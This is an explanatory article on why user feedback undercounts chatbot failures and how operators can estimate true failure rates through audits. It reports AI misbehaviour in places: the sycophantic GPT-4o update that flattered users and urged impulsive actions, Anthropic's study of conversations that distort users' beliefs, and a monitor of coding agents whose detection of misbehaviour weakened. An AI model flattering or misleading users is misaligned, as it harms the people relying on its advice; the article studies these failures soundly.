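The few users who click a feedback button without being asked aren't typical. According to ZenML's summary, OpenAI found that users mostly gave feedback on extremely good or extremely bad interactions, so ordinary failures may go unreported. Correcting for who clicks requires a statistical model.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were somewhat more likely to rate answers. Among 78 respondents who hadn't used any of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them (35%).

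Of the respondents who used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least half of the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the rate of 0.6% in Google's logs, though the products differ and the survey was designed to recruit people who had given feedback. Respondents could also have counted a long session in which they clicked only once as a time they used the buttons. A survey like this is therefore a poor way for an operator to estimate how many answers get a rating.

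The form also limits what users can tell the operator. In 2023, ChatGPT followed a thumbs-down with a text box and checkboxes based on whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. By May 2024 it offered a list of categories where the text box had been. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out several consequences of this kind of design:

- Users can't change their feedback after submitting it. Someone who gives a thumbs-up and learns a week later that the quotation was invented has no way to correct the record.
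- Each form concerns one answer and comes from one person, so it suits factual errors better than problems that only show up across many answers, such as worse advice for one group of people.
- Few people write comments. Only 29% of respondents had ever sent any, compared with 76% who had used the thumbs, and social or ethical concerns were the least common main reason for writing.

An absence of complaints about bias is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot isn't biased.

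Users' written comments are often too short to sort. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, quote real comments such as "wrong" and "The flow is not natural". They interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback, involving common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built a chat interface with six features to address them. In a test with 20 people, users gave feedback more often and in more detail than they did with ordinary ChatGPT.

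Better comments would make sorting easier, though a new form that brings in more of them also causes stimulated reporting.

### Complaints typed in the chat

Many users who never click the thumbs buttons will tell the chatbot that it got something wrong, because they want a better answer. Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for positive or negative feeling in the messages that developers typed after an answer. The model found such feeling in about 8% of all turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating.

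These messages still can't cover the last answer in a conversation, because no user message follows it. That excludes 200,000 of the million answers in the invented deployment. About a third of the conversations at Google had only one user message, so those users never complained about an answer in a later message. A user who leaves without complaining wasn't necessarily happy. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explained that satisfied users often just leave, but users who have given up also leave without comment.

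A widely used scheme for sorting typed feedback comes from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). It has one positive category and four negative ones:

- **Rephrasing:** the user asks for the same thing again in different words.
- **Pointing out an error without correcting it:** "that's wrong".
- **Pointing out an error and correcting it:** the user also explains what the answer should have been.
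- **Asking for clarification:** the user wants information that the answer left out.

Users directly say that the chatbot failed only when they point out an error. They may rephrase a question because their first version was unclear, or ask for more detail after a good answer.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied this scheme to every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which category it belonged to.

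In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Very little of the feedback was positive.

Yet an automatic search of WildChat, which Sharma and colleagues cite, found feedback in only 38,992 of about 1.02 million conversations, or just under 4%. Part of the gap must come from the choice of conversations, since all 34 in the hand-labelled set had at least two user messages. Liu and colleagues' broad definition of feedback, which includes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", also contributes. The rest of the gap may be feedback that the automatic search missed.

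Automatic detectors miss a lot of feedback. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instructions with examples and asked it to find the feedback in their conversations. It found 35.9% of the real feedback (its recall), and 61.1% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback (its precision). On an easier test, which used short excerpts that all ended in feedback, recall was 69.2%. An operator who relied on that test would expect to catch almost twice as many complaints.

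Correcting the count works much like the basic formula:

real feedback messages = flagged messages × detector precision ÷ detector recall

If the detector flags 10,000 messages, about 6,110 of them contain feedback. These are 35.9% of all the messages that contain feedback, so there must be about 17,000 in total. The raw count of 10,000 is therefore 41% too low, and it would be even lower without the false alarms, which offset some of the missed messages.

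A change in the detector can also be mistaken for a change in the chatbot. Liu and colleagues tested an older set of instructions, which had a recall of 27.0% and a precision of 76.0%. With those instructions, the model would flag about 6,000 messages in the same logs. An operator who switched to the newer instructions would see the number of flagged messages rise by 65%, even if users typed the same things.

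These corrections are only as accurate as the two rates, and the precision figure is less impressive than it looks. People had marked feedback in 271 of the 327 later messages, so if a program had flagged messages at random, 83% of its flags would have been correct. Precision could be lower in ordinary logs, where feedback is less common, so an operator needs to measure both rates on a random sample of its own conversations.

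The Google study points to a similar problem with recall. Nam and colleagues checked 50 messages from each category by hand, and people disagreed with about a quarter of the "neutral" labels. The model had labelled about 75% of turns neutral. If about a quarter of those labels were wrong, it missed positive or negative feeling in about 19% of turns, more than twice the 8% it flagged.

Even a perfect detector would count complaints rather than failures. Nam and colleagues warn that a correct answer may frustrate a developer and a subtly wrong one may please them. Refusals seem to be a minor problem, since Liu and colleagues found them in under 3% of answers, and answers that drew negative feedback were no more likely to be refusals. Liu and colleagues had to assume that each message referred to the answer just before it, although users sometimes go back to an earlier one.

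### Tickets, public posts and app reviews

Support tickets come mainly from people with something to gain, such as a refund. Public posts come from a minority of users. Only about 20% of the people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey had shared feedback about ChatGPT outside the product, most often on X, even though the survey reached unusually keen users.

App reviews are the easiest source for an outsider to collect. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) gathered 3 million reviews of 90 apps with AI features and looked for reports of hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical output. They kept the roughly 350,000 reviews that contained words such as "chatbot" or "generated", then narrowed these to the 20,000 that also contained phrases such as "made up" or "makes no sense". Two researchers read 1,000 of these.

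The main estimate is that about 1.75% of reviews reported a hallucination. This is a share of the reviews that keyword searches had already picked out as relevant to AI errors, not an error rate. If the percentage is of the 20,000 reviews, it amounts to 350 complaints. The table shows what share those 350 would be of each set of reviews, assuming they were all among the 1,000 that the researchers read.

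| Reviews | Number | Share reporting a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Read by the researchers | 1,000 | 35% |
| With words suggesting a hallucination | 20,000 | 1.75% |
| With words about AI | 350,000 | 0.1% |
| All | 3,000,000 | about 0.01% |

None of these percentages shows how often the apps were wrong, because nobody outside the companies knows how many answers the reviewers received. If each reviewer had received 100 answers, there would be about one complaint per million answers. That still wouldn't be a failure rate, since most people who get a false answer don't write a review about it.

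Massenon and colleagues describe the 1,000 reviews both as a stratified random sample and as the top results of a ranking. If they came from the top of the ranking, the other 19,000 probably contain a smaller share of hallucination reports. The ranking also gave extra weight to angry language and low star ratings, so a polite four-star review that mentioned an invented fact was less likely to reach the researchers.

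The study is more useful for showing what users complain about. Factual errors made up 38% of the reports, nonsensical or irrelevant output 25%, and invented information 15%. But invented information could easily be more common than nonsense in the answers themselves, because users can recognise nonsense immediately and may never notice that information is invented.

### Checking a sample of reports

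Once the operator has a clean list, reviewers can estimate report precision by checking a random sample against the written definition. In the invented deployment, suppose they check 400 of the 5,000 answers with a thumbs-down and find 240 real failures. The estimated precision is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 65%, or about 2,750 to 3,250 valid reports. Each channel needs its own sample. Any rare type of failure does too, because a type that makes up 2% of the reports would appear only about eight times in a sample of 400.

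Typed complaints may have particularly low precision. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used one model to extract negative feedback from real conversations and another to decide whether each point would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The second model judged that only 47.9% of the points would. Much of the rest was personal, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86%. If the written definition excludes personal preferences, probably fewer than half of such complaints describe real failures.

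Language models can overlook the problems that users point out, so they shouldn't do all the checking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models rewrite faulty answers, once with the user's complaint and once without it. They then took the cases where only the rewrite that used the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two answers was better. In real conversations, it chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases when a large model had done the rewriting and 54% when a small one had. The judge could also declare a tie, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

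The results from real conversations are not very reliable, because another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed poorly with a human reviewer (a kappa of 0.24). The researchers also planted errors in good answers, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account. The judging model agreed with human judgment much better on these (0.81), but even with such clear errors it chose the fixed answer in only 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one.

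Comparing two whole answers is harder than checking one complaint, since a judge may rate the faulty answer higher for its style. The good agreement on planted errors came from a model that was given the problem and only had to decide whether the new answer fixed it. An operator could reasonably use a model to sort reports if it is given the complaint along with the answer.

People should still check the sample used to estimate precision, especially if the alternative is to use the model that gave the answers. In another test with planted errors, a model chose the correct answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the error by itself, but 72% when it had needed the user's complaint. If a model rejects valid complaints, the precision estimate will be too low, and so will the estimated failure rate.

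## Failures that users miss or approve of

An operator can check a sample of complaints to estimate how many are valid, but this doesn't measure failures that nobody complained about. Some failures look like correct answers, so users don't notice them. Others please users, who may give them a thumbs-up. Both kinds are underrepresented in user reports, and collecting more reports doesn't fix this.

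### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often people miss errors by planting them in a chatbot's answers. Tiffany Li of Stevens Institute of Technology and collaborators built an introductory statistics chatbot and programmed it to make specific factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants had a report button under every answer, could check a textbook or a search engine, and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems. They still had only about a 15% chance, on average, of successfully reporting an error.

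This is close to a measured reported share for a chatbot, since it combines noticing an error with reporting it, and it implies a multiplier of about 6.7. The multiplier would probably be higher for ordinary users, who get no bonus and no instruction to look for mistakes. However, people who already knew some statistics might have caught more errors than these learners did. The errors also lowered scores on the practice problems. Participants who encountered them got 25% to 30% of the problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

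In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether people noticed failures and whether they reported them. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with a chatbot, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Each person saw three answers of about 200 words, two of which each broke a stated requirement (for instance, by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive). The requirements stayed on the screen next to the answer. For half the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences.

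Participants could accept each answer or write a request for changes. At the end, the researchers explained each planted error and asked whether the participant had noticed it.

| | Chatbot asked no questions | Chatbot asked questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% |
| Described the error in their request | 38% | 30% |
| Accepted the faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
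| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |

Participants failed to report errors mostly because they didn't notice them. When they said they had noticed an error, they had described it in their request 72% of the time. Real users would probably report far fewer of the errors they notice, because they don't have to fill in a page about every answer as these participants did.

The questions made people more satisfied and less careful. Participants who answered them spent an average of 55 seconds reading each chatbot answer instead of 81, and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. They also noticed and described errors less often, but these differences were too small to rule out chance. An operator who added such questions could see ratings improve while the chatbot made just as many errors.

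The 50% in the table is also for errors that are fairly easy to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues tested answers that broke a requirement and answers that contradicted their own sources. Six people caught the broken requirement and one caught the factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment. One in 21 is about 5%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 24%. Even if users reported every factual error they noticed, the multiplier could be from about 4 to 800.

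Users also missed errors in early ChatGPT answers. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, and participants in its user study overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. The 52% error rate is long out of date, but users may overlook more than 39% of current models' errors if model developers have mostly removed the ones that were easy to spot.

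### Expertise and tone

Experts miss many errors too. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors properly, and that they submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. All but one sent at least one reply with an error in it, as Medical Economics notes. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. An operator who surveyed them would have received mostly favorable answers, even though they were passing the tool's errors on to patients.

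Invented citations are hard to spot, even for specialists. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged a model's answers to scholarly questions in their own fields. False citation details were very common in the answers, but the experts rarely caught them. One expert noticed a false citation only because the model had got the expert's own name wrong. When experts later worked from a list of error types, certain kinds of hallucination were among the errors they found most often. They could evidently recognise these errors but hadn't thought to look for them.

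Without a list, people tend to rely on whether an answer seems good. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and 58% of that group said poor content quality was the main sign. A well-written false answer lacks that sign. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had encountered any, and some of the 18% who said they hadn't were probably wrong.

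The chance of a report also depends on the user. In the statistics experiment, people who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often, while non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report them. If a chatbot made as many errors for non-native speakers as for native speakers, it would seem from user reports to serve non-native speakers better.

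Li attributes some of the misplaced trust to how eloquent and confident chatbots sound. In a later experiment, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, changed the chatbot's writing style. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The share of errors that users notice therefore depends partly on writing style, so an update that makes answers longer or smoother could reduce complaints without improving accuracy.

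### The GPT-4o update

Users may also like an answer because of its flaws. A *sycophantic* chatbot flatters users or agrees with them instead of giving good advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

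OpenAI used data from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training the update and in deciding to release it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that in part of the training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

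Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Thumbs ratings were a poor check on this update because users' liking for agreeable answers could affect both the training signal and the test.

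User feedback did help after the release, evidently because enough people disliked the flattery to draw attention to it. OpenAI lists feedback among the signals it monitored over the next two days, by the end of which it was clear that something was wrong. But complaints couldn't show how often the model had given flattering bad advice, since users who enjoyed the advice had no reason to complain. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

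Controlled studies also find that people like flattery, though the effect is modest. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so a thumbs-up for an agreeable answer is weak evidence of a failure.

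*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people associated an excited tone, but not an obsequious one, with good qualities in a chatbot. Complaints about flattery are therefore likely to be about grovelling, and enthusiastic praise for a bad plan may go unreported.

### How users rate disempowering conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has data on how users rate conversations that might harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or make personal decisions for them. Examples include confirming a user's theory that the government is stalking them, or writing every message they send to a romantic partner.

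The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk was that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. To study ratings, they classified more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

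| Type of conversation | Share of ratings that were thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that wasn't really their own | Below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Below average |

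Users gave lower ratings when they had acted on advice in ways that didn't fit their values, but not when they had come to believe something false. Most users with false beliefs appeared to keep believing them, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied.

The low ratings in the last two rows are partly a result of the method, because the signs of harm often included expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The study also did not follow the same users before and after they acted. The high ratings should be read with some caution too, because each one applied to a whole conversation and the user may have liked another part of it. Some conversations with disempowerment potential may also have done no harm.

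Even so, the results suggest that ratings can mislead about which harms are more common. Users rated conversations well when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, but not when there were signs that they had acted against their values. The signs of false beliefs were more than twice as common in the 1.5 million conversations (0.048% against 0.018%).

Changes in ratings data over time are also hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the period. But as Anthropic points out in its summary of the study, users may have had fewer basic failures to complain about as models improved, which would make other problems a larger share of the feedback.

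### How reports can reverse a ranking

Suppose the 42,800 failures in the invented deployment include 2,000 broken links, 6,000 false citations and 12,000 pieces of flattering bad advice. A user who clicks a broken link sees the problem immediately. Few users look up a citation, and fewer recognise bad advice that they wanted to hear. Some who do recognise it may be too embarrassed to report it, or may have already stopped using the product.

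| Failure | Number | Share that users notice | Share of noticed failures that users report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken link | 2,000 | 90% (1,800) | 30% | 540 |
| False citation | 6,000 | 20% (1,200) | 25% | 300 |
| Flattering bad advice | 12,000 | 5% (600) | 10% | 60 |

An operator who fixed these failures in order of complaints would start with the links, the least common failure, and might never get to the advice, which is the most common failure but has the fewest reports.

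The reversal doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Users report 27% of the broken links (90% × 30%) and 0.5% of the bad advice (5% × 10%), so a broken link is 54 times as likely to be reported. Bad advice would have to be 54 times as common as broken links to produce as many reports, which would mean 108,000 answers, more than a tenth of the chatbot's total that month. In general, reports put two types of failure in the wrong order whenever users report a larger share of the rarer type and the ratio between the two shares is larger than the ratio between the true numbers of failures.

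Positive ratings make this worse. Suppose users also give a thumbs-up to 3% of the flattering bad advice, or 360 answers. Then 360 of the 420 ratings for this failure, or 86%, are positive. If the operator replaced all the bad advice with honest advice that nobody rated, the dashboard would lose 360 thumbs-up and only 60 thumbs-down. Fixing this failure, the most common of the three, would therefore lower the chatbot's overall share of positive ratings unless that share was above 86%.

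A separate multiplier for each type of failure would rank them correctly, but the operator would need to know that the multiplier for bad advice is 200. If the operator believed that users reported 2% of bad advice instead of 0.5%, the estimate would be 3,000 cases, and false citations would seem twice as common as bad advice. Even with the right multiplier, chance could move an estimate based on only 60 reports between about 9,000 and 15,000.

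### Asking later, asking everyone and asking experts

Users don't have to judge an answer immediately. Later feedback should help when bad advice has visible consequences. Claude users who regretted acting on its advice gave low ratings, which is some evidence for this. An operator could ask people a few weeks later how the advice had worked out, and could also let them change old ratings.

But delay doesn't help when users never find out that they were wrong, as when someone still believes an invented quotation a year later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also warn that people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so. Some advice turns out badly through bad luck, so the operator would still have to check whether the original answer was a failure.

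Surveys can recover errors that users noticed but didn't report. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who had answered no preliminary questions described 38% of the errors in their requests and later said they had noticed 50%. The survey question recovered 12 of the 62 missing percentage points, or about a fifth. That share is probably too high, because the researchers explained each error before asking about it, which an operator can't do for errors it doesn't know about. Some participants may also have convinced themselves afterwards that they had noticed.

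In the invented example, a perfect survey of what users had noticed would find 1,800 broken links, 1,200 false citations and 600 pieces of bad advice. These counts are much larger than the numbers of reports, but the three kinds of failure are still in the wrong order.

Expert users are worth asking about errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise. If each physician in Biro and colleagues' study had a 30% chance of catching an error, and they missed errors independently, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of five physicians reading the same draft caught it. In practice they would probably miss some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. Experts also ask different questions from other people, so a doctor's complaints about their own conversations reveal little about the advice that the chatbot gives to a worried parent.

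Experts can catch many more of these failures if the operator sets up an audit, giving them a random sample of the answers sent to all users, a list of error types and enough time to look up the citations. The list has to include bad advice that flatters the user, because reviewers who pick the answers they like may favour flattery just as users do.

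## Measuring the reported share by auditing a sample

An operator can estimate both the failure rate and the reported share by auditing reported and unreported answers separately, and can then use that share to interpret later reports.

### Why checking complaints is not enough

Operators who check only the answers that users complained about, perhaps because those are already in a queue, introduce an error that epidemiologists call *verification bias*. In medicine, it arises when doctors give a definitive test mainly to people whose quick screening test came back positive. The screening test then seems to catch almost every case, because doctors rarely look for cases among the people who tested negative.

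In the invented deployment, reviewers who read only thumbs-down answers would learn that 60% of them are real failures. But users had reported every failure the reviewers found, so the reported share would seem to be 100%. The true share depends on the 995,000 answers that nobody checked:

| Failure rate among unreported answers | Total failures | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 100% |
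| 1% | 12,950 | 23% |
| 4% | 42,800 | 7% |
| 10% | 102,500 | 3% |

Checking all 5,000 thumbs-down would confirm the figure of 3,000 reported failures, but it wouldn't show which row is right. Adding unreported answers to the audit doesn't help if engineers pick them because they look suspicious, since suspicious answers probably fail much more often than the rest.

### The two-part audit

The solution is to check a random sample from each group:

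1. Divide the month's answers into those with a report and those without.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Shuffle the samples together, and have reviewers check every answer against the written definition without knowing which ones users reported.
4. Multiply each sample's failure rate by the number of answers in its group.
5. Divide the estimated number of reported failures by the estimated total.

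Suppose the operator checks 500 answers with a thumbs-down and 2,000 without.

| | Answers | Checked | Failures found | Failure rate | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 5,000 | 500 | 300 | 60% | 3,000 |
| No thumbs-down | 995,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 39,800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 380 | 4.28% | 42,800 |

The reported share is 3,000 ÷ 42,800, or 7%. The analyst has found the example's true values using only numbers a real operator could get.

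The weighting in step 4 is essential because each thumbs-down answer in the sample represents 10 answers, while each of the others represents about 498. Pooling the samples without weights would give 380 failures in 2,500 answers, a rate of 15.2%, and would suggest that users had reported 300 of the 380, or 79%.

Reviewers shouldn't know which answers users reported, because they would probably look harder for errors in those and make the reported share look too high. But a complaint may point to an error that the reviewer would otherwise miss. Reviewers can therefore judge every answer before reading any complaints, then read the complaints and record any verdicts they change. The reported share should come from the first verdicts, because only those are reached in the same way for reported and unreported answers.

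"Reported" here means a thumbs-down. A failure described only in a support ticket would count as unreported. An operator who wants the share reported through any channel has to put every answer with any kind of report in the reported group.

### The margin of error

A different random sample would have given a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

number of answers in the group × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate) ÷ number checked)

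The standard error is 995,000 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 2,000), or about 4,360 failures, for the unreported answers and about 110 for the reported ones. Because the two samples are independent, the standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is still about 4,360. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the total is 42,800 ± 8,500, or about 34,000 to 51,000 failures.

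Dividing the 3,000 reported failures by each end of that range gives a reported share of about 6% to 9% and a multiplier of about 11 to 17. This treats the 3,000 as exact, but allowing for its small error barely changes these ranges.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 80 failures in the unreported sample. Each adds about 498 failures to the estimated total, so a reviewer who passes two bad answers lowers the estimate by about 1,000.

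The range is also too narrow if the answers in the sample aren't independent. One misunderstanding in a conversation can spoil several answers in a row. If reviewers check five answers in each of 400 conversations, and the correlation between failures in the same conversation is 0.2, the 2,000 checks give only about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. Reviewers need to read the earlier messages to judge an answer, but it is better to check only one answer per conversation and use the rest as context.

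### Dividing the checking budget

At ten minutes each, 2,500 checks take more than 400 hours, so it matters how the operator divides them. The best split depends on which number the operator most wants to estimate.

To estimate total failures most precisely, reviewers should spend nearly all their checks on unreported answers. The standard rule is to divide the checks in proportion to each group's size times √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate)), which gives about 30 reported answers and 2,470 unreported ones. For estimating the reported share, the best split is about 360 and 2,140, because that estimate also depends on the number of reported failures. The example's split of 500 and 2,000 is almost as good for this purpose and gives a better estimate of the reports' precision.

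A simple random sample of 2,500 answers would estimate the total slightly better than the two-part audit, with a margin of about 7,900 instead of 8,500. But it would contain only about 107 failures, and users would have reported only seven or eight of them. Seven reported failures out of 107 would give a range of about 3% to 13% for the reported share.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. An operator can reduce the margin without adding checks by using an automatic filter to divide the unreported answers further. Suppose the filter marks 100,000 of them as suspicious, and these include 25,000 of the 39,800 unreported failures. If reviewers check about 550 suspicious answers and 1,450 others, and the analyst weights each group by its size, the margin falls by about a fifth. Without the filter, the same reduction would take more than 1,000 extra checks. Even if the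 filter makes many mistakes, the estimate stays unbiased, because reviewers check a random sample of each group.

The audit can also give a separate reported share for each common type of failure. An earlier example divided the 42,800 failures into obvious ones, of which users report 22%, and hidden ones, of which they report 2%. The audit would typically find these numbers:

| Kind of failure | Found among 500 reported answers | Found among 2,000 unreported answers | Estimated reported share | 95% range |
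|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 235 | 17 | 22% | 15% to 31% |
| Hidden | 64 | 63 | 2% | 1.4% to 2.8% |

The ranges are wide, but they are far enough apart to show that the two kinds need different multipliers. This method doesn't work for types that appear only once or twice in the sample, and harms too rare to appear at all need other methods.

### Correcting for mistakes by the checker

So far we have assumed that reviewers are always right. Two numbers measure their accuracy: *sensitivity*, the share of real failures they mark as failures, and *specificity*, the share of acceptable answers they pass.

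A checker's count includes the real failures that it catches and the acceptable answers that it wrongly marks:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

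If checkers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% had produced the same audit results, the failure rate among unreported answers would be (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 2.6% instead of 4%. Only about 41 of the 80 answers they marked as failures would be real failures, and they would have missed about 10 others.

The same correction raises the failure rate among thumbs-down answers from 60% to about 74%, because failures are so common there that missed failures outnumber false alarms. The total would be about 29,200 failures, of which users reported about 3,700, so the reported share would be about 13% instead of 7%.

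Small differences in specificity have a very large effect. The table keeps the audit results and the sensitivity of 80% the same.

| Specificity | Failure rate among unreported answers | Total failures | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 53,500 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.8% | about 41,500 | 9% |
| 98% | 2.6% | about 29,200 | 13% |
| 97% | 1.3% | about 16,600 | 22% |
| 96% | 0% | about 3,700 | 100% |

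If checkers wrongly mark 4% of acceptable answers as failures (a specificity of 96%), false alarms alone can explain all 80 failures in the unreported sample. With a lower specificity, the formula would give a negative failure rate, which means the assumed specificity is wrong or chance has distorted the sample.

Sensitivity affects the total number of failures but matters less for the reported share. The formula divides both groups' rates by the same number (0.78 in the example), so sensitivity cancels out when the analyst divides one count by the other.

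But this is true only if reviewers are equally sensitive to reported and unreported failures, and they probably aren't. Users tend to report the most obvious failures, which reviewers will also find more easily. If sensitivity were 90% for reported failures and 70% for unreported ones, the reported share would be about 10% instead of 13%. The operator can roughly estimate sensitivity for reported failures by reading the complaints. If they reveal one more failure for every four that reviewers had already found, sensitivity was about 80%. Unreported failures have no complaints to check against, so to estimate sensitivity for them, experts have to recheck some of the answers that the first reviewers passed.

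The operator also has to estimate specificity from a sample. Suppose checkers look at 500 answers that experts consider acceptable and wrongly mark 10 of them as failures. The estimate is 98%, but the 95% range is about 96.4% to 98.9%. Across that range, the estimated number of unreported failures is anywhere from about 5,000 to 37,000, even before including the audit's own margin of error. Having experts recheck every unreported answer that checkers mark as a failure is therefore more accurate, and it takes less work. In the example, this requires only 80 checks and removes most of the false alarms.

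### Using a language model as the checker

A language model can check far more answers than people can, but its mistakes don't average out. If it wrongly marks 2% of acceptable answers as failures, it will still do so after checking a million, so the estimated failure rate will be wrong despite its small margin of error.

Recent work on model judges therefore combines a large number of model verdicts with a small number of expert ones. One approach is to measure the model's sensitivity and specificity on answers that experts have checked, then apply the Rogan-Gladen formula and include the uncertainty of both measurements in the final range. Another is *prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in 2023. In a version of it that suits an audit, the model checks a large random sample, experts check a random part of it, and the analyst calculates

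estimated rate = expert rate in the small sample + weight × (model's rate in the large sample − model's rate in the small sample)

Suppose experts find failures in 2.8% of the small sample. The model marks 4.4% of the small sample as failures but only 4% of the large one, so the small sample seems to contain more failures than usual. With a weight of 0.5, we subtract half of that 0.4-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 2.6%. This adjustment corrects only for chance differences between the samples. If the model overstates the failure rate by the same amount in both samples, the error cancels out.

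How much this helps depends on how accurate the model is. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 98% and a large sample of 100,000, the best weight is about 0.5, and 2,000 expert checks give as precise an estimate as about 3,300 would without the model. Giving the model full weight would bring almost no benefit, because its labels differ from the experts' about as often as failures occur. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.8%, the 2,000 checks would be equivalent to about 14,000.

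A model's sensitivity also depends on which failures it has to find. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it tested GPT-5.5, describes a model that monitors the company's coding agents for misbehaviour. The monitor caught 97.6% of cases in a set of 21 that people had labelled serious, but only 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. OpenAI then removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test whether it would still recognise that type. The monitor rated less than half of the serious cases as serious, although it rated 95% of them at the next level down or higher. An operator who tests a model judge only on clear examples of known errors will overestimate its sensitivity.

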